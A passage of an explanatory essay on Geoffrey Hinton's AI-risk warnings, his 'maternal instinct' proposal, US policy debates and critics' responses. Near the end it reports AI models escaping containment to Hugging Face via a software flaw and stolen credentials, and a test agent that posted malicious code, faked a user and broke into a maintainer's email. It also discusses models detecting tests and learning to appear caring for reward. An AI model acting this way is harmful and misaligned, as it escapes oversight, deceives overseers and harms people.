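The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, before the attack. It concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not enough to do so, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it used to be, and bad behaviour may partly be a reaction to being tested. The report supports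 Hinton's view that the danger deserves attention, but gives no basis for a figure of 10 or 20%.

### AI as a mother

Hinton thinks that if people cannot stay in charge by being cleverer than AI, their best hope is an AI that cares about them. He gave an early version of the idea in 2023 in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said people might be able to keep AI systems "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", though he added, "But maybe not."

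At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said the one good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave her instincts that make the baby's crying hard to ignore. He proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would look after people even once it was much more powerful than they are.

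The proposal uses the subgoal argument in humans' favor. A superintelligence could probably rewrite its own goals, so a restriction it merely tolerated might not last. A mother who could switch off her concern for her child would refuse, because she does not want the child to die. An AI that cared about people would keep that concern for the same reason.

LeCun was fairly sympathetic. He wrote that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan to build AI that can act only on the goals people give it, within fixed limits that include empathy and obedience to humans. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, disliked the comparison and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. A mother often overrules a small child for its own good, and although the child eventually grows up, humanity in Hinton's picture never would.

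A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, in animals with bodies and hormones, and it still sometimes fails. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and a system that cares about people can behave exactly like one that has learned to appear caring because it earns rewards. If developers could reliably tell the two apart and produce the first, they would have solved most of the problem that worries Hinton. His proposal describes what a solution would look like, but he conceded in Las Vegas that he did not know how to achieve it technically.

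## What his warnings changed in public debate and policy

The most ambitious claim about Hinton's departure is that it made human extinction a respectable subject for politicians and newspapers, and the weeks that followed give this some support. He said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes, and Royle reports that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk all wanted his advice. On 30 May 2023 he was the first signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio signed too, as did the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to see how many others shared them.

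In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* reports similar discussions at the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm. Downing Street also consulted Hinton, who told the BBC in 2024 that he had recommended a universal basic income, which Britain has not adopted.

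But much of this was under way before he left. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. More than 30,000 people had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, in which they asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, according to an NPR report carried by KUNC (2023). The White House had called the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting on 4 May, three days after the news about Hinton, and European lawmakers were already speeding up their talks on AI rules. Hinton was not a witness when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI that July. The witnesses included Bengio and the textbook author Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, as Press Herald noted.

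Opinion polls don't show whether Hinton's warnings changed public opinion. On 3 April 2023, four weeks before his announcement, YouGov asked about 20,000 American adults whether they worried that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned, so he did not introduce the public to the idea. In Pew Research Center surveys of about 11,000 Americans each, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The rise is large, but ChatGPT's spread, the pause letter and Hinton's interviews all fall between the two surveys, and Pew's question was not about extinction.

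The dangers of AI were already in the news, and Hinton probably became the most credible person warning about them. Critics could dismiss warnings from the heads of AI companies as advertising, and Musk was starting an AI company himself. Hinton had better scientific credentials than any of them and had just given up his job. He did have a financial interest in AI through his investment in Cohere, but the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

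### From open letters to a Nobel Prize

"I'm not a policy guy," Hinton told the Guardian that May. He had no simple remedy, and he told Reuters that a pause in AI development was "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). His demands became more specific over the next three years.

The first big test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, test whether the models could cause catastrophic harm, and keep a way to shut them down. The state could have sued developers if they broke the rules and a disaster followed. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29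 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

Hinton lost that fight, though not completely. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Companies must disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, but the law leaves most of the choices to them.

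Nine days after the veto, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics and used it to repeat his warning. Fortune (2024) called him "a walking paradox", honoured for the discovery that now worried him most. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December, he called for urgent research on how to prevent AI systems from wanting to take control. The prize gave him another large audience, but an award for physics lends no scientific support to his estimate of the danger.

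He also signed the 2024 Beijing and Venice statements from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Venice statement called for each country to set up an authority to handle AI incidents and proposed an international body in the longer term, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025, he and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

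None of this slowed the industry. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) observed that AI companies kept growing while most governments, including Canada's, seemed reluctant to hinder them. Hinton blamed lobbying for Donald Trump's attempt to prevent regulation in the United States and called the attempt "crazy" on CNN, The Daily Beast reported.

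### The Senate briefing and the bills

By September 2026, American senators were more willing to listen. Sanders invited them to a private, one-hour briefing on the 16th with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The programme included no speakers from AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year left to set limits.

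Hinton told The Atlantic that the senators had responded well to his comparison between AI and medicines. Drug companies must prove to regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it, and he wants independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way. He thought voluntary slowdowns by AI companies were better than nothing, but not enough. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, because its purpose is "not to stop people getting rich by developing things".

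The comparison with medicines explains why a company should not be the only judge of its own product. It fits less well with the steering wheel comparison, because a drug regulator can act as a brake by refusing to approve a medicine, and a test that no model could fail would not protect anyone. AI is also harder to test than a drug. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to patients, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will seek control. Testing before sale could also come too late, because a company can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it.

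Hinton's other positions are harder to reconcile with steering. He had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and two days before the briefing, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that he wanted development to slow down. The most sensible reading is that he would let companies build and sell AI that passes independent tests but stop them from building superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe, which would slow development considerably.

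Members of Congress had several bills before them that autumn:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
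| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| John Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Require a kill switch controlled by the company |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate | Ban superintelligence permanently; create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to what Hinton asked for, but the senators introduced it in 2025, a year before he briefed them. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, had also called on the Senate floor for independent testing the day before the briefing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sanders announced his ban a week after the briefing (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), though he had proposed one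 before Hinton spoke.

On the day of the briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but another Republican objected and blocked it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) describes a government-controlled switch, but Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that companies would control it. Hinton doubted that either kind would work for long, which is consistent with his view of AI's persuasive power.

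Republican leaders did not share his urgency. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the old Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A new law would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

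Events seem to have moved Congress more than Hinton did. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Solender traces the new cooperation between the parties to warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI the week before. Hinton had been giving a similar warning for more than three years. Politicians had already shown that they respond faster to accidents than to forecasts when he told Channel 4 News on 20 November that he feared an AI "Chernobyl".

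His latest proposal grew out of such an accident. The OpenAI models reached Hugging Face in July by finding an unknown software flaw that gave them internet access and then using stolen credentials, as Fortune (2026) explained. On 13 October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, according to Constantin. The body would also record containment failures. This request is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, and easier to check, because investigators can reconstruct an escape. It still depends on the American government, and Hinton said that same day that the country's president understands "almost nothing" about AI.

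### Present harms and earlier critics

Some of Hinton's former colleagues were angry in May 2023. Timnit Gebru had led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020, when Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, though the company said she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Meredith Whittaker had left in 2019 after helping to organise the protests against Project Maven. She says Google pushed her out, but the company says she chose to leave.

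Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper on 2 May 2023 that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. He also said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and that it was easier to speak out after leaving a company.

Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, calling his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and saying she had not seen him support colleagues who took risks much earlier in their careers. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that a senior figure who stays silent while the company punishes others helps make it unsafe. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that discrimination is existential for the people it hurts. Mitchell told the Associated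 Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over present harms and worry about something farther off. Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues who wrote the disputed paper with them had made the wider argument in March, in a reply to the pause letter that said it ignored the harm AI companies were already doing.

The complaint about his silence is largely fair. Hinton was a Google vice president when Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, and a public statement from him would have been influential. He did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. His remark on CNN is defensible if he meant only that extinction would be worse than discrimination because it would kill everyone. But the likelihood of a harm matters as well as its size, and biased systems were already hurting people, while his estimate of the chance of extinction was a guess.

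Whittaker's objection to Hinton's claims about the danger itself is weaker. She said there was no evidence that language models were conscious and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument about subgoals does not require consciousness, and the agents that reached Hugging Face did a good deal of damage before anyone shut them down.

Researchers have partly tested whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. Everyone then rated the different risks.

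The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely throughout. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

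This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited money and time. A senator who spends an hour on rogue agents has one hour less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts another part of the complaint, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people more afraid.

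Hinton has also talked more about present harms than his critics feared in 2023. At a Georgetown University forum with Sanders on 18 November 2025, he spent much of an hour on job losses and also discussed autonomous weapons, according to NextShark's *'Godfather of AI' warns of AI's dangers*. He has given much less prominence to discrimination, which was Gebru's subject.

### Whether to leave or stay

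Hinton's departure gave later dissenters an example to follow, and he has publicly supported several of them. In June 2024, he and Bengio endorsed a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the companies to be more open about risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

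There is no evidence that Coxon resigned because of Hinton, and Coxon, unlike Hinton, condemned his employer. Hinton probably influenced how the story was received, because reporters could set Hubinger's startling figure beside the one that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had been giving for years.

Bengio went further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit. One argument for leaving is that their presence makes a company look responsible while their work helps it build the next model. Hinton's remark that employees censor themselves supports this argument, as does Alexander Turner's failure to stop Google's Pentagon agreement from inside.

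The case for staying at an AI company is also strong. The most capable models are inside the companies, where outsiders cannot study them. If cautious people leave, less cautious ones may take over their work. Hubinger's statement shows that an employee can sometimes speak as bluntly as someone who has resigned. Drawing on current knowledge of Anthropic's plans, he said the company still had none for keeping superintelligence under human control. That same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, decided to return and join its board and safety committee, while warning that most people could die if the company lost control of superintelligence.

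The events of September suggest that the two approaches help each other. Coxon's resignation attracted attention, and Hubinger's support made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Within weeks, as Ma noted, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call to slow development of the most advanced models, though the attack on Hugging Face had also given them a reason to do so. Whittaker prefers a third approach, in which employees stay and collectively refuse to do certain work. This worked against Maven but not against the later Pentagon agreement.

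Hinton has not treated Christiano's return to OpenAI as a betrayal. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the two shared the stage in November at the Hinton Lectures, an AI safety event in Toronto. Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Christiano had helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Both men called this method a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for wanting to help.

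Christiano's example came from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risks within six to twelve months.
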